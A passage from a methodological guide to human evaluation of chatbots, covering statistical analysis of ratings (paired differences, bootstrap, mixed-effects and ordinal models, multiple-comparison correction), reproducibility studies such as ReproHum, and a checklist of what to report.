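Going from 100 to 1,000 items with the same three raters requires ten times as many ratings and barely reduces the smallest difference the evaluation can detect. Dividing the original 100 items among 30 raters requires no extra ratings and can detect differences half as large, although the evaluator has to recruit and train more people. These figures are slightly optimistic for the designs with three raters, because three people are too few to give a good estimate of how much preferences vary.

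The DSTC11 test's standard error of 0.015 also accounts for chance in the choice of items but not for a rater's consistent preferences across items, so the true uncertainty was probably larger.

### Analyzing the ratings

Once the evaluator has ratings of several systems, with each rating coded by item, rater and system, the analysis has five steps.

1. **Compare systems on the same items.** Suppose system A scores 5, 4, 2, 5 and 3 on five questions, and system B scores 4, 4, 1, 5 and 2. A's lead is 0.6. Treating the scores as two unrelated groups gives a standard error of 0.94, because some questions are much harder than others. Taking the difference on each question (1, 0, 1, 0 and 1) removes that variation and gives a standard error of 0.24. The comparison should use only questions that both systems answered, with the same raters scoring both.

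2. **Resample items and raters.** A method called the *bootstrap* shows how much the result depends on who and what happened to be in the study. A program draws as many items as there were originally, at random and with repeats allowed, and does the same with raters. It recalculates the difference from the ratings that belong to both a drawn item and a drawn rater, counting each as often as the draws require. After several thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the differences form a confidence interval. Responses from the same conversation should be drawn together because they are not independent. The program can also record each system's rank in every round. With the DSTC11 figures and the assumed standard deviation, resampling the items alone would put team 8 ahead of team 6 in about 31% of rounds.

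3. **Fit a model that separates the sources of variation.** *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* recommends a *mixed-effects model*. For two systems, it can be written as

   rating = b + w + i + (d + w′ + i′) × X + e

X is 0 for the first system and 1 for the second, b is the first system's average, and d is the difference between the systems, which the evaluator wants to estimate. The term w is the rater's severity, i is the item's difficulty, w′ is the rater's preference for the second system, i′ is how well the item suits that system, and e is the remaining noise. This model works better than simple averages when some raters scored more items than others.

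The model still treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5. An *ordinal model* instead estimates where raters place the boundaries between points. It suits ratings that cluster at one end of the scale. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* cites evidence that treating such ratings as evenly spaced numbers makes real differences harder to detect, though most studies do so. If the two models rank the systems differently, the evaluator should report both rankings.

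4. **Correct for the number of comparisons.** Seven finalists make 21 pairs and twelve make 66. If all twelve were equally good, testing every pair at the 5% level would still produce about three significant differences on average. Holm's method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With 21 pairs, the smallest has to be below 0.05 / 21 = 0.0024, the next below 0.05 / 20, and so on until one fails. The evaluator then treats that pair and all the remaining ones as unresolved. Stricter tests need more data. To detect a difference of 0.1 at the strictest of these levels takes about 960 items instead of 502. Testing accuracy and appropriateness separately doubles the number of comparisons again.

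5. **Publish a range of ranks.** System A may be significantly better than C while B is not significantly different from either, so dividing the systems into neat groups does not always work. "Team 8 ranked between first and fifth in 95% of resamples" describes the evidence better than "second place". A competition that has to name one winner can still do so, but should fix the tie-breaking rule in advance.

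A statistically significant difference may still be too small to matter. With 87,000 items, the organizers could perhaps have shown that team 6 was 0.0076 points better, but hotel guests would not notice the difference.

### Repeating the evaluation

A confidence interval accounts for chance in the choice of items and raters, but not for a different recruitment platform, a misread instruction or a mistake in a script. Thomson, Reiter and colleagues (2025) note that identical experiments can produce different results because of poor experimental practice as well as differences in items or raters. Checking whether a result holds therefore requires running the evaluation again.

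ReproHum, a project involving laboratories in several countries, set out to repeat published evaluations of language systems. In *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) started with 177 papers and found 116 that looked suitable. They wrote to the researchers, got replies for 45 papers, and obtained enough information about 20. Often a graduate student had left and nobody had kept the files. When the team prepared to repeat six of the experiments, they found flaws in five. They decided to standardize each experiment, correct it where necessary, and run the new version twice, rather than compare a repeat with a flawed original.

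In a companion study, *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) estimate that public information is enough to rerun only about 5% of human evaluations in the field. They also reviewed five earlier repeats that compared rankings, and the order of the systems changed on at least one quality in each.

Later repeats gave more varied results. The table shows three of these repeats, taken from *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025). Both columns list the systems' scores in the same order.

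| What raters judged | Raters in the repeat | Original scores | Repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability of questions about children's stories, from 1 to 5 | 5 | 4.95, 4.71, 4.08 | 4.38, 3.85, 3.14 |
| Share of scientific definitions in which both raters found an error | 2 | 67%, 33%, 16% | 54%, 51%, 57% |
| Which of two paraphrases is closer in meaning, from −100 to 100 | 120 | 58, −6, −12, −39 | 57, −3, −9, −46 |

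The readability scores fell by 0.6 to 0.9 points, but the order stayed the same. As in the challenge rounds, the average depended on who did the rating, so a reader could learn nothing about the systems by comparing one's 4.08 from the first study with another's 4.38 from the second. The second row is closest to an accuracy task, since the raters could check facts online, and its ranking did not hold. With two raters, one person's idea of what counts as an error can decide the result.

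Across 26 sets of experiments from 2023 to 2025, Belz and colleagues found that scores tended to repeat better with more raters, fewer answer options, and relative judgments instead of direct ratings. Part of the advantage of relative judgments comes from their design, which removes the effect of rater severity. Belz and colleagues measured reproducibility by the spread of the scores relative to their mean. By that measure, the readability study was only moderately reproducible, although its ranking repeated perfectly. For an evaluator who needs a ranking, whether the order repeats matters more than the spread of the scores.

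A failed reproduction does not show which result is wrong. In *ReproHum #0927-03*, Dinkar, Abercrombie and Rieser could not reproduce a fluency evaluation, but they had limited information about the original study and no access to its participants. In the study of scientific definitions, language models given the same task ranked the systems as the original raters had. This makes the original order more credible but may not settle the matter, because models and raters can share a mistake.

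Evaluators can avoid some of these problems. *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP* (2024) recommends registering the plan in advance, testing the code more carefully and running more pilots. A simple test is to have a colleague rate a few responses whose scores are obvious, then check that the results file assigns each score to the right system. The evaluator can also have a second group of workers rate 200 of the same items a few weeks later, to see before publication whether the leading system changes.

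### What to report

*Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) points out that human ratings increasingly serve as the standard for testing model judges. People who never see the original raters therefore depend on the study's report, which often omits basic details. When Belz and colleagues checked 26 randomly chosen experiments for their companion study, they could establish the number of participants in 14, the instructions in three, and whether there was a training session in one.

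A report on a chatbot evaluation should include:

- the version and settings of each system, and the date it produced its responses
- the number of items, how the evaluator selected them, and which systems failed to answer some of them
- a picture of every screen, with the complete instructions, the exact question and the description of each point on the scale
- the dialogue context and reference knowledge that raters saw in each task
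- whether raters saw responses singly or together, in what order, and whether reference responses or distractors were among them
- the recruitment platform, the workers' languages, any qualification test or training, the pay, and the median time per item
- the total number of raters, the ratings per item and per rater, and whether anyone did both tasks
- the rules for excluding raters, when the evaluator set them, and the results with and without the excluded ratings
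- the exact agreement coefficient with its weights, for single ratings and for averages
- the number of responses at each score, for accuracy and appropriateness separately, before any penalty or weighting
- the difference between systems with a confidence interval, the test used, the two systems in each test, and the correction for multiple comparisons
- the smallest difference the study was designed to detect
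- the responses, the analysis code, and every individual rating with anonymous codes for rater and item

Belz and colleagues recommend the Human Evaluation Datasheet (HEDS), a standard form for recording many of these details. Filling it in before the study starts helps researchers notice decisions they haven't made yet, such as whether to randomize the order of responses.

If space is short, the individual ratings are the most valuable item on the list to publish. With the DSTC11 ratings, anyone could replace the assumed standard deviation of 0.8 with the real one, calculate how closely the raters agreed, and find out whether the ratings support team 6's win.
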